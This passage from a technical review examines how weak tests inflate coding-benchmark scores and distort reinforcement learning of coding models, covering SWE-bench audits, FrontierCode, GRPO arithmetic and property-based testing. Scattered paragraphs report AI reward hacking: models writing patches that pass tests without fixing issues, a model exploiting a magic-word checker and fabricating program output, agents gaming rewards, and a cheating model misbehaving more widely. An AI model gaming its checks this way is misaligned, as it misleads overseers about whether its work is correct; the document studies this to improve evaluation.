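These percentages measure disagreement between two sets of tests. A hidden test that checks for an unstated detail would make a correct patch look overfitted, and a weak hidden test would pass a wrong patch. Even so, the percentages are a reason for caution when an agent reports that its own tests pass. Better reproduction tests would help only partly. Wu and colleagues note that even when the repair system had the developers' own reproduction tests, some patches passed them but failed the withheld regression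 tests.

### Patches that maintainers would refuse

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study that used human reviewers instead of tests to judge AI-written code. Four maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches for 95 Verified tasks from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Five models wrote the patches, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

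The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. To correct for inconsistency between reviewers, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model whose patches maintainers accepted for 34% of tasks would score 50%. After this correction, the models still scored an average of 24.2 points lower with maintainers than with tests, and METR concluded that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged. Without the correction, the average gap was 34.9 points.

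That half is not an error rate. Reviewers gave a main reason for each refusal, and the choices included failure to resolve the issue, damage to other code, and poor code quality. Only the first two concern wrong behaviour, since a patch that is verbose or ignores a project's conventions can still do what the issue asks on every input.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers more often found that its passing patches did not resolve the issue. With Claude 4 Opus, many outright test failures were replaced by patches whose main fault was code quality. GPT-5 had more trouble with quality than Anthropic's models did. A rising merge rate can therefore reflect tidier code as well as more correct code.

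Several conditions of the study affect how its result applies to everyday work. Unlike human contributors, the models had only one attempt and could not respond to comments. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, but they ignored the lack of new tests, which favoured the models. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and newer models may do better.

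As the 68% figure for human patches suggests, expert review is itself an inconsistent test oracle. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five opinions on each. All five agreed on only 118 patches.

### Tests that reject correct work

The studies so far looked mainly for false acceptances. In the February 2026 audit described in the first section, OpenAI looked for false rejections, in which tests fail correct code. The audit covered 138 Verified tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts at each. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and 82 tasks were judged seriously flawed. Of these, 49 had tests that required particular implementation details, 26 had tests for functionality that the description had not requested, and 7 had other problems.

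One task asked for type annotation support in a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. A solution that puts the same logic in a function with another name fails before any test of its behaviour can run. Another task came from a SymPy pull request that fixed three problems, but the description given to the model covers only one. A model that fixed only that problem would still fail tests for the other two.

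The 59.4% rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI selected, which a strong model had trouble with. If the other 362 tasks had no flaws, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. That is still higher than the estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 5% to 10% of tasks were incorrect, ambiguous or impossible. Part of the difference may come from how strictly each group defined a flaw.

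METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This result need not conflict with the counts of flawed tasks, because a patch that fails unfair tests can also be wrong. The sample is also small, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

Unfair tests also favour models that have seen the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that this parameter might have been added to Django around version 4.1, information that was not in the issue.

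OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each of the 286, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their judgements put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

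Some of those faults were tests that checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so either total could be too low.

False acceptances raise a benchmark's score and false rejections lower it. The two may partly cancel in an average, but that does not help anyone who needs to know whether a particular patch is correct. Stricter tests can also reduce false acceptances while adding false rejections. SWE-ABS, covered in the section on mutation testing, strengthened the tests for Verified, but found 53 tasks whose new tests were tied to details of the reference patch and had to revise or remove them.

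### FrontierCode and the current benchmarks

By late 2026 both benchmarks had become much less useful for comparing the best models. Scores on Verified were close to the maximum, and OpenAI no longer endorsed Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

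*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented a benchmark that directly tests whether a maintainer would merge a patch, which is the question METR asked. The company Cognition built the benchmark's 150 tasks with maintainers from 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. A patch that misses any requirement classed as a blocker scores zero. Other patches receive a weighted score that also reflects qualities such as style and readability.

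To reduce false acceptances, each task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. To reduce false rejections, the author also writes a valid solution that differs from the intended one and checks that it passes. For some tasks, a language model adapts the tests to the names and wording that an agent chose. This could have prevented valid solutions from being rejected in the `get_annotation` case, but the model can also make mistakes. The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, which is some evidence that they can detect the problem.

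Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode improves on earlier benchmarks by 81%. They describe this in one place as a lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro's, and in another as fewer false positives and false negatives. These are different quantities, so the figure does not establish how often FrontierCode accepts wrong code.

A patch can also fail on FrontierCode when its output is correct. One task asks for a helper function that prints every warning in a C++ program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output was the same, but the patch missed a blocker because a later change to the helper could send only the first line somewhere else.

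Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has larger tasks and stricter requirements than version 1.1, and its reference solutions change 67% more files on average. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. A patch that misses a blocker scores zero and no patch can score above 100%, so at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's attempts must have cleared every blocker. Attempts that missed a blocker may have failed on correctness, scope or design, so the score does not show how many patches were wrong.

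### Rates by denominator and method

The table gives the main results with the group that each rate describes.

| Source | What the rate counts | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 passing patches on Verified | All the developers' tests | 68 failed (7.8%) |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 patches | Tests aimed at differences from the reference patch | 260 differed (29.6%) |
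| Wang and colleagues | 77 of the 260 that differed | Inspection by hand | 22 wrong, 4 correct, 51 undecided |
| Yu and colleagues | 584 passing patches on 26 Verified tasks with weak tests | Added tests | 92 wrong (about 16%) |
| Yu and colleagues | 599 passing patches on 23 Lite tasks with weak tests | Added tests | 170 wrong (about 28%) |
| *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* | 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed generated tests | Hidden tests | 50 failed (21.8%) |
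| *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* | 176 GPT-4o patches that passed generated tests | Hidden tests | 58 failed (33.0%) |
| METR | 265 passing patches on 95 Verified tasks | Review by maintainers | About half refused, for any reason, after correction |
| OpenAI | 138 Verified tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | Review by engineers | 82 tasks flawed (59.4%) |
| OpenAI | 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, 286 of them reviewed closely | Agents with a researcher, or five engineers | 200 or 249 tasks broken (27.4% or 34.1%) |

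An average of these percentages would have no clear meaning. OpenAI's rates are shares of tasks, and the others are shares of patches. A patch can be listed as a failure in the table because it gave a wrong answer, differed from the reference patch, or was written in a style a maintainer disliked. Several groups contain only cases that the researchers already had reason to suspect. The studies also share tasks and some coding systems, so a combined total could include the same patch more than once.

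Even identical methods would give different rates for different sources of code because, as the previous section showed, the chance that a passing program is wrong depends on both the tests and how often the model writes correct programs. Wu and colleagues cite a collection of plausible patches from PraPR, an older kind of repair tool, in which 1,905 of 1,988 (96%) were wrong. Wang and colleagues estimated 11% for their three systems. None of the patch studies in the table covers the leading models of late 2026, whose rate could be lower because they solve more tasks, or higher on harder tasks with weak tests.

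## Training a model on tests that accept wrong programs

When tests accept a wrong program in a benchmark, this affects only the model's score, but in training it also changes the model. The harm depends on how often the tests accept wrong programs and whether they accept the same ones every time.

### Eight attempts at one task

GRPO, the training algorithm from the first section, turns the reward for each attempt at a task into an advantage:

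A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the reward for that attempt, m is the average reward for the group of attempts and s is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to write that program again, and a negative one makes it less likely. A larger advantage has a stronger effect.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at `dedupe`. Two are the correct loop, two are `sorted(set(xs))`, and four fail at least one of the three original tests. Half the attempts get a reward of 1, so the mean reward m and the standard deviation s are both 0.5. Every passing program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and every failing program gets −1.

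If we add the test `assert dedupe([2, 1, 2]) == [2, 1]`, the sorted version fails. Only two of the eight attempts then pass, so m = 0.25 and s = √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The correct loop gets 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and everything else gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

| Attempts | Advantage with the three original tests | Advantage with the fourth test added |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct loops | +1 | +1.73 |
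| Two sorted versions | +1 | −0.58 |
| Four other wrong programs | −1 | −0.58 |

With the original tests, training reinforces the sorted version as strongly as the correct loop, and reinforces the loop less than it would with the fourth test. If the four failing programs eventually disappear and the eight attempts are split equally between sorted versions and correct loops, all eight pass and every advantage is zero. The model then stops learning from this task, although half its programs are still wrong.

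Weak tests do more harm on a task that the model cannot yet solve. If two wrong programs pass and the other six attempts fail, the two that pass each get an advantage of +1.73, and the model learns to write wrong programs like them. With better tests, all eight would fail and the model would learn nothing from the task.

### Why a persistent error does not average out

Flaky tests cause random reward errors, but the three `dedupe` tests cause a persistent one, because they accept `sorted(set(xs))` every time the model writes it.

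Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain why a model can tolerate a good deal of random error. Take the group above with all four tests, and suppose that with probability p something reverses all eight results, so that passes count as failures and failures as passes. This changes the sign of every advantage. Over many such groups, the average advantage is

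(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

If p = 0.2, the correct loop gets +1.04 on average and the sorted version gets −0.35. Both numbers are closer to zero than before but have the right sign, so training still moves the model towards the loop. With only the three original tests and no random error, the sorted version gets +1 each time this group comes up, so repetition reinforces the mistake.

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems and reversed the results of whole groups at random, with a new draw each time a problem was used. They scored the model by the share of tests its programs passed on 90 other problems, with a penalty for badly formatted answers. Late in training, the score without added errors was 0.890. The average score stayed within one percentage point of that at error rates of up to 20%, was two points lower at 30%, and fell substantially at 40%. These estimates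 are uncertain, and at 20% the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The researchers state that these experiments do not model persistent blind spots. They came closer in two runs where another model, the judge, predicted whether each test would pass, so that errors could depend on the code. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the true score fell after its peak while the judge's ratings rose. This could happen if the model had learned to write programs that the judge wrongly approved, but one run with each judge is not enough to establish the cause.

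#### When the false acceptance rate changes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much random error GRPO can withstand in theory. Let c be the share of correct programs that pass and f the share of incorrect programs that pass. The expected advantage of a correct program is then higher than that of an incorrect one by

(c − f) / s.

In this theory, if c is greater than f, training favours correct programs and the share of wrong programs eventually falls to zero. Test errors only slow this down. If c equals f, the model learns nothing useful, and if c is less than f, it gets worse. Rad and colleagues saw the same switch from improvement to decline when they trained Qwen2.5 3B on Python tasks with randomly altered rewards.

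Real training runs have a limited length, so slower learning can still mean a worse model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, compares two such runs in which c − f was 0.3. The run with mostly false rejections ended with a score of 16.0, and the one with mostly false acceptances ended with 14.6. Training without added errors gave 20.8.

The theory assumes that every incorrect program has the same chance of passing, which isn't true in the `dedupe` example. Every correct program passes, and so do two of the six incorrect ones, so c − f starts at 2/3 and the example looks safe by this measure. But both of the incorrect programs that pass are the sorted version. As training removes the others, the sorted version makes up a growing share of the incorrect programs, so f rises towards 1 and c − f falls towards zero.

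The model could even end up writing only the sorted version, if it wrote that version more often than the loop at the start. Tests that accept both versions treat both as correct, and in the theory, when several programs are correct, the one that was most common at the start crowds out the rest.

#### Experiments with planted errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested persistent errors directly by planting them in an otherwise accurate checker. Two models were trained on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They answered about 20% correctly before training and about 90% after training with the accurate checker.

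Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. Persistent false rejections also delayed learning, even in an extreme case where the checker rejected every answer in English. In that case, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

Persistent false acceptances did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close to the right one, the false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, and learning stalled. When the checker accepted any answer containing a chosen word, final accuracy depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the accurate checker. The model added "Certainly" and mostly went on reasoning correctly, but with "python" it wrote code that it could not run and made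 up the output.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict these results. In one experiment, the researchers halved the range of near-miss answers that the checker accepted by keeping only those on one side of the right answer. The checker made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, probably because the reward now pushed the model's answers toward that side. Using the accurate checker at every tenth step largely fixed the stalled runs, but the researchers had to use it at every second step to prevent the collapse.

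These errors were artificial and the task was arithmetic, so the experiments show what effects persistent errors can have, but not how often test suites have those effects. A program like `sorted(set(xs))` seems closer to a near-miss answer than to one containing a magic word, since it does much of what the task requires. Stalled learning would therefore be more likely than collapse.

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi similarly found that the harm depends less on how often a checker makes mistakes than on whether the model can learn to trigger them. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

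### An audit of training tasks

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that persistent false acceptances are common in the tasks people use to train coding agents. Rajan took 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from the Astropy and Django projects and asked a model to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. The model saw the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the beginning of the reference patch. For each task, another model then wrote a script that ran the patches and the reference patch on 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results.

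On 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%), Claude Sonnet 4 found a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, found one on 57.8% of the tasks on average over three runs, and on 35 tasks in at least one run. The tests were the same, so the rate depends on which model is searching for their weaknesses. A model that improves during training may likewise find wrong programs that pass the tests and that it could not have written at the start.

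The 57.8% is the share of tasks on which the model, which was trying to write wrong patches, succeeded at least once. It is not the share of ordinary patches that are wrong. A patch may also differ from the reference on something the issue leaves open. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the issue describes, the rates fell to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

Rajan also examined patches written without any instruction to make them wrong. SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks with planted bugs, includes 5,016 records of agents at work. Its creators kept only records whose patches passed the tests, then trained the model SWE-agent-LM-32B to imitate them. The tests therefore filtered what the model learned to copy, much as a reward does.

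Rajan ran 873 of these patches beside the reference fixes, and 169 of them (19.4%) gave a different result on an input that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 and judged 60 (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong fixes. It judged 91 differences harmless, such as a change in the order of results, and could not decide about 18. One wrong fix, for a program that recognises programming languages using components called lexers, loaded only 400 of the 589 lexers.

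The 6.9% depends on a model's judgement, and no person labelled any of the cases. A second model, run without the first one's verdicts, classified 56 of the same 60 patches as wrong, plus another 32. The rate is 6.4% counting only patches that both models classified as wrong, and 10.5% counting those that either did. The 873 patches exclude those identical to the reference, so the rate for all patches would be slightly lower. The same procedure gave 5.4% on R2E-Gym, a second training collection.

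Rajan makes no claim about how these patches affected the models trained on them. Measuring that effect requires training the same model twice, once with weak tests and once with better ones.

### A direct comparison

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran such an experiment in July after registering the main questions and the criteria for answering them. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B with GRPO on 250 MBPP problems, using groups of eight attempts. One version of the model received rewards based on the original tests, which number about three per problem. For the other version, the additional tests in MBPP+, about 105 per problem, replaced the originals. Everything else was the same. Zhang ran the comparison with five random seeds, training for 400 steps each time.

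The original tests raised the average training reward by 8.37 percentage points, making training look more successful than it was. But on 292 problems that neither model had trained on, the model trained with the additional tests did 0.20 points better. The 95% upper limit on the difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point maximum that Zhang had set in advance for a small loss.

However, training did not improve either version much. The gains were 2.3 to 2.9 points on the unseen MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 on a second set, or about 2 points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that. The experiment therefore rules out a large absolute difference, but weak tests may still have kept the model from learning a sizeable part of what it could have.

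#### What the original tests rewarded

A program that passes the original tests but fails the additional ones may still be correct, because the additional tests have faults too. Zhang drew up rules for identifying which of these programs were truly wrong, had a person approve the rules, and applied them to all 2,821 such programs from the first model's training. The rules classed 47.57% as truly wrong. The rest included correct programs that failed because of a faulty test, an input that the problem did not permit, or a time limit. The estimate fell from 68.84% as Zhang revised the rules to recognise more of these cases. For two other small models, the figures were 45.37% and 62.78%.

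In some groups, only wrong programs earned a reward. Among groups with at least one passing program, 11.9% had none that also passed the additional tests. Zhang estimates that only about half of the programs that fail just the additional tests are truly wrong, so the share of groups in which only wrong programs earned a reward was probably lower.

Despite this, the model did not become more likely to write these programs. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Before training, the models already made most of the same characteristic mistakes. Zhang concludes that the weak tests let existing mistakes through rather than leading the model to discover new ones. Longer runs of 800 steps with the other two models showed no growth either, though for one of them the statistical test was too weak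 to rule out a modest rise.

This is partly because GRPO gives correct and falsely accepted programs the same advantage when they appear in the same group, so the reward does not favor the wrong ones. The planted word "python" worked differently because it gave the model an easier way to earn the reward than doing the sum.

The average could still hide losses on particular problems. On 47 unseen problems whose original tests were known to be weak, the version trained on the original tests did 1.60 points worse. Zhang treats this result as exploratory because the analysis was chosen after seeing the data. With a second model, the version trained on the original tests did better by a similar amount.

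Zhang also found a way to locate the weak tests before training with little compute. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and Zhang measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. Problems with a higher share tended to have more false acceptances during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. About half of the false acceptances came from 18 of the 250 problems, so someone with limited time could begin by checking the tests for those.

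The programs in this experiment look like honest attempts. Deliberate tampering with tests is a separate problem. *The Verification Horizon* reports that agents resolved 28.57% of tasks by gaming the reward, and that monitoring their behaviour and checking task quality cut this share to 0.56%. Zhang cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks then misbehaved more widely.

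### Studies that found larger gains

Other researchers have found that better tests or better tasks do produce better models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison to Zhang's in *Arctic-SWE*, using whole repositories. They began with 17,861 training tasks whose tests failed before the reference fix and passed after it. An agent then wrote plausible wrong patches for each task and ran the tests on them. On 5,351 tasks (30%), a wrong patch earned the full reward.

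The researchers strengthened the tests for most of these tasks and trained Qwen3.5 4B twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with the strengthened ones. They scored both versions on 483 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The model trained with the strengthened tests reached 59.1% at step 200, while the one trained with the original tests never scored above 55.5% in 350 steps. The untrained model had scored 47.4%, so the difference is large compared with the total gain from training.

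As in Zhang's experiment, the weaker tests made training look better than it was. Liu and colleagues counted a task as mastered and stopped using it once all eight attempts in a group had passed. By step 250, the model had mastered 40.9% of the tasks according to the original tests and 29.0% according to the strengthened ones. This rule may also have made false acceptances more harmful, because if eight wrong programs pass, the task is dropped and the model gets no further chance to learn the correct solution.

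*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares two sets of tests for about 5,000 programming competition problems, one from an existing collection called TACO and one new. Qwen3 4B was trained with each set and evaluated on 105 other problems. Before this training, the model solved 38.5% on a single attempt. Training with the TACO tests lowered this to 37.0%, and training with the new tests raised it to 39.4%. With ten attempts at each problem, the model solved 60 of the 105 after training with the TACO tests and 68 after training with the new ones.

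False acceptances may not account for all of that difference, because the new tests also reject fewer correct programs. He and his colleagues ran both sets of tests on programs by an older 7-billion-parameter model. Of the programs that passed the TACO tests, 61% were correct, compared with 79% for the new tests. The TACO tests rejected 21% of correct programs, and the new tests rejected 8%.

*The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team used an agent to find tasks with unclear instructions or tests that did not match the instructions, and removed those tasks before training an internal model. The model improved on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and scored about the same on SWE-bench Verified. Tasks that the model had never solved were much more likely to have these faults, which suggests that part of the gain came from removing tasks where even good solutions failed.

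| Study | Model | What differed in training | Result on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | About 3 or about 105 tests per problem, on 250 short problems | 0.20 points better with more tests |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.5 4B | Original or strengthened tests, on 4,889 repository tasks | 59.1% at step 200, against at most 55.5% by step 350 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | TACO or new tests, on about 5,000 competition problems | 39.4% against 37.0% on one attempt |
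| *The Verification Horizon* | An internal Qwen-Turbo model | All tasks or only those judged clear and well tested | Better on two benchmarks, similar on a third |

Several differences could explain why Liu and colleagues found a much larger effect than Zhang. Every task in Liu's comparison had tests known to accept a wrong patch, whereas Zhang's first check found such tests for only 77 of 250 problems. Liu's model was larger and improved much more during training, which allowed a larger difference to appear. Repository tasks also allow more ways to write an incomplete solution than short functions do.

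Zhang planned the main analysis in advance and ran it with five seeds, while Liu and colleagues used a single seed for most of their comparisons. Some of their 3.6-point gap could therefore be chance, although the version with strengthened tests led at every step where they compared the two. Their final scores also come from SWE-bench Verified, whose tests accept some wrong patches. Together, the studies give good reason to strengthen tests for repository tasks before training on them. It is not yet clear how much of the benefit comes from removing false acceptances alone, because only two studies, Zhang's and Liu and colleagues', changed the tests for that purpose while keeping the tasks the same, and their results disagree.

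Strengthening tests can make them reject correct programs. When Rajan had a model write tests to block known wrong patches, 61.9% of the new tests failed on the reference patch, so using them as rewards would have penalised correct work. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues kept a new check only if the reference passed it and the check followed from the issue or from the software's established public behaviour. Rajan later obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data by running each new test on both the reference and the wrong patch. Both methods start from a particular wrong patch, so they can miss errors that nobody has yet written. Rewards for detecting mutants, covered in the section on mutation testing, are meant to narrow this gap.

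## Property-based testing

In property-based testing, a programmer states a condition that every correct output must meet, and a computer generates inputs to look for one whose output violates it. This can find errors without starting from a known wrong program. Claessen and Hughes (2000) popularised the method with *QuickCheck*, a tool of about 300 lines for Haskell. The best-known tool for Python is Hypothesis.

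### A property, a generator and a search

As defined in the first section, S(x, y) means that y is an acceptable output for the input x. A property P(x, y) is a condition that follows from the specification, so P(x, y) holds whenever S(x, y) does. If P(x, p(x)) is false for even one permitted x, the program p is wrong. But P may be weaker than S, in which case a wrong program can satisfy P on every input.

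For `dedupe`, three properties together amount to the full specification of the output. The result has no duplicates, it has the same set of elements as the input, and it keeps them in order of first appearance. A Hypothesis test can check all three:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_dedupe(xs):
    ys = dedupe(xs)
    assert len(ys) == len(set(ys))           # no duplicates
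    assert set(ys) == set(xs)                # same elements
    positions = [xs.index(y) for y in ys]
    assert positions == sorted(positions)    # order of first appearance
```

The line that starts with `@given` is the generator. It makes Hypothesis draw 100 lists of integers by default, including the empty list and lists with repeated or negative numbers. Nobody has to work out the right output for any of these lists.

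The faulty candidate, `sorted(set(xs))`, always returns a list with no duplicates and the same set of elements as the input, so testing those two properties cannot expose the error, however many lists are generated. Testing the order property can. If the generator produces `[12, 5, 12, 40]`, the candidate returns `[5, 12, 40]`. These numbers first appear in the input at positions 1, 0 and 3, which are out of order, so the last assertion fails.

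Hypothesis then shrinks the input by trying simpler versions and keeping those that still fail. It drops 40 and the second 12, leaving `[12, 5]`, which still fails. It can't drop either remaining number, because the candidate is right whenever the input has fewer than two different numbers. It then replaces 12 with 1 and 5 with 0, which gives `[1, 0]`. The candidate turns this into `[0, 1]`, and a programmer who sees that can guess the cause at once.

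The original QuickCheck printed a failing input without simplifying it. Andy Gill, an early user, added a way to list smaller values similar to a given one, so that the tool could look for a simpler failure. Claessen and Hughes report that this sometimes led to much smaller counterexamples and saved a lot of time understanding bugs.

### Kinds of property

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, give an AI agent a list of property types to look for. The main ones are:

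- An invariant is a condition on a single output, such as "`dedupe(xs)` is never longer than `xs`".
- A round trip undoes an operation, as when decoding an encoded message gives back the original.
- Idempotence means that a second application changes nothing, as in `dedupe(dedupe(xs)) == dedupe(xs)`.
- A comparison with a simple model checks, for instance, that a fast sorting routine agrees with a slow and obvious one. (The section on differential testing covers comparison with a full reference program.)
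- A metamorphic relation connects the outputs for related inputs, such as sin(π − x) = sin(x).

Metamorphic relations are useful when the right output is unknown or hard to find. For example, a test can check that the sine of 2 equals the sine of π − 2 without knowing the correct value of either.

`dedupe` satisfies a metamorphic relation that follows from Wadler's law in the section on types. Negating every number and then removing duplicates gives the same list as removing duplicates and then negating. The sorted candidate breaks this relation on every list with at least two different numbers, because negation reverses ascending order. It breaks the order property only on lists whose numbers are not already in ascending order. The negation relation therefore catches this error on more lists, but it misses other errors. In the table, "fails" means at least one list breaks the property.

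| Wrong candidate | No duplicates | Same elements | Order of first appearance | Idempotence | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the distinct elements | holds | holds | fails | holds | fails |
| Return the input unchanged | fails | holds | fails | holds | holds |
| Always return the empty list | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Remove adjacent duplicates only | fails | holds | fails | holds | holds |

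All four wrong programs are idempotent, so a test of idempotence alone would accept every one of them.

### Why the generator matters

A property can fail only on inputs that the generator produces. If a random list contains k different values, the candidate that sorts its output gives the right answer with probability 1/k!, because that is the chance that the values first appear in ascending order. One-element lists therefore never expose the error, while a hundred lists with at least three different values each almost certainly would.

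When Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list, QuickCheck generated random lists and discarded those that were not in order. Every list of length 0 or 1 is ordered, but only half the lists of length 2 are, and the share keeps falling as lists get longer. In one run of 100 tests, only 19 inserted a number into a list with more than one element. A custom generator that builds ordered lists directly solved this problem.

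Their tests of unification, an algorithm that looks for substitutions to make two expressions equal, were worse. The program passed every property, but in over 95% of the relevant tests one of the two expressions was a single variable, which is the easy case. The researchers warn that such results can give a false sense of security. They wrote a generator that makes both expressions from a single one by replacing parts of it with variables in two different ways, and the share of easy cases fell to between 20% and 25%.

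The range of values the generator draws from also affects whether a test catches the bug. A function that returns its input unchanged is wrong only if the list contains a repeat. If the generator drew five numbers uniformly from all 32-bit integers, only about one list in 430 million would contain a repeat, so the wrong function would almost always pass. If it drew them from 0 to 9, about 70% of lists would contain a repeat.

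For the same reason, the 3/n limit from the section on passing tests applies at best to inputs like the generator's, which may be very different from those in real use. Code coverage is an unreliable way to judge a generator, so *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing generators, scores them by how well they find bugs planted by hand.

### Properties that models write

Property-based testing requires someone to think of the properties. When Claessen and Hughes tested a unification program, they found that stating the properties correctly took perhaps more work than writing the program, and the only errors QuickCheck found were in the specification. Language models can now write properties, but a model that misunderstands a task may make the same mistake in its code and its tests.

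*Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation* (He, Shao and colleagues, 2025) argues that properties are less likely to repeat the code's mistakes. Suppose a model writes a program to factorise numbers into primes but doesn't account for repeated primes. For 12, the program may return `[2, 3]`, and the model may write a test that expects `[2, 3]`. Checking the property that the factors multiply to the original number exposes the mistake, because 2 × 3 is 6, not 12.

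In their system, a model writes a program. In a separate role, the model writes up to five properties based on the problem description. It also writes a script that generates 20 inputs. The system discards any property check that rejects a known correct answer from the public tests. If the program breaks a property, the system gives the model the shortest failing input and the model revises the program, for up to five rounds.

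DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-32B solved 64.4% of 880 competition problems without feedback. Feedback from the public tests raised this to 70.6%, and adding properties raised it to 74.5%. Feedback from the hidden tests that decide the score would have raised it to 77.7%, so the properties closed a little over half of the remaining gap. Showing the model the longest failing input instead of the shortest reduced the score to 71.5%, so small counterexamples seem to help models as they help people.

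A weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, wrote accurate checks far more often than it wrote correct programs:

| Difficulty | Solved on the first attempt | Accurate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.4% | 82.4% |
| Medium | 17.5% | 62.8% |
| Hard | 1.1% | 48.9% |

The comparison makes the checks look somewhat better than they are, because an accurate check may cover only part of what a problem requires. He and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to tell in advance whether a property is complete. The checks also didn't help this model much on hard problems, where its score rose only from 1.1% to 2.6%. Even after a check shows that an answer is wrong, a model may still be unable to produce the algorithm the problem needs.

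#### Properties against examples

*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compared property tests with example tests on 16 HumanEval problems whose reference solutions have faults that the larger HumanEval+ tests expose. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both kinds of test. Each kind caught 11 of the faults, and together they caught 13.

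Whether the tests caught a fault depended heavily on the inputs they tried. The reference solution for computing Fibonacci numbers is slow, and it ran out of time when the property tests tried inputs up to 100. This exposed the fault even though one of the model's properties was only that the result is never negative. The example tests stopped at 35. Another function returns one value if n is prime and a different value otherwise. Its reference solution treats zero and negative numbers as prime. The property tests missed this because the model's generators produced only n ≥ 1, while the example tests included 0, −1 and −7. Sixteen problems are too few to rank the methods, but the results are a good reason to use both.

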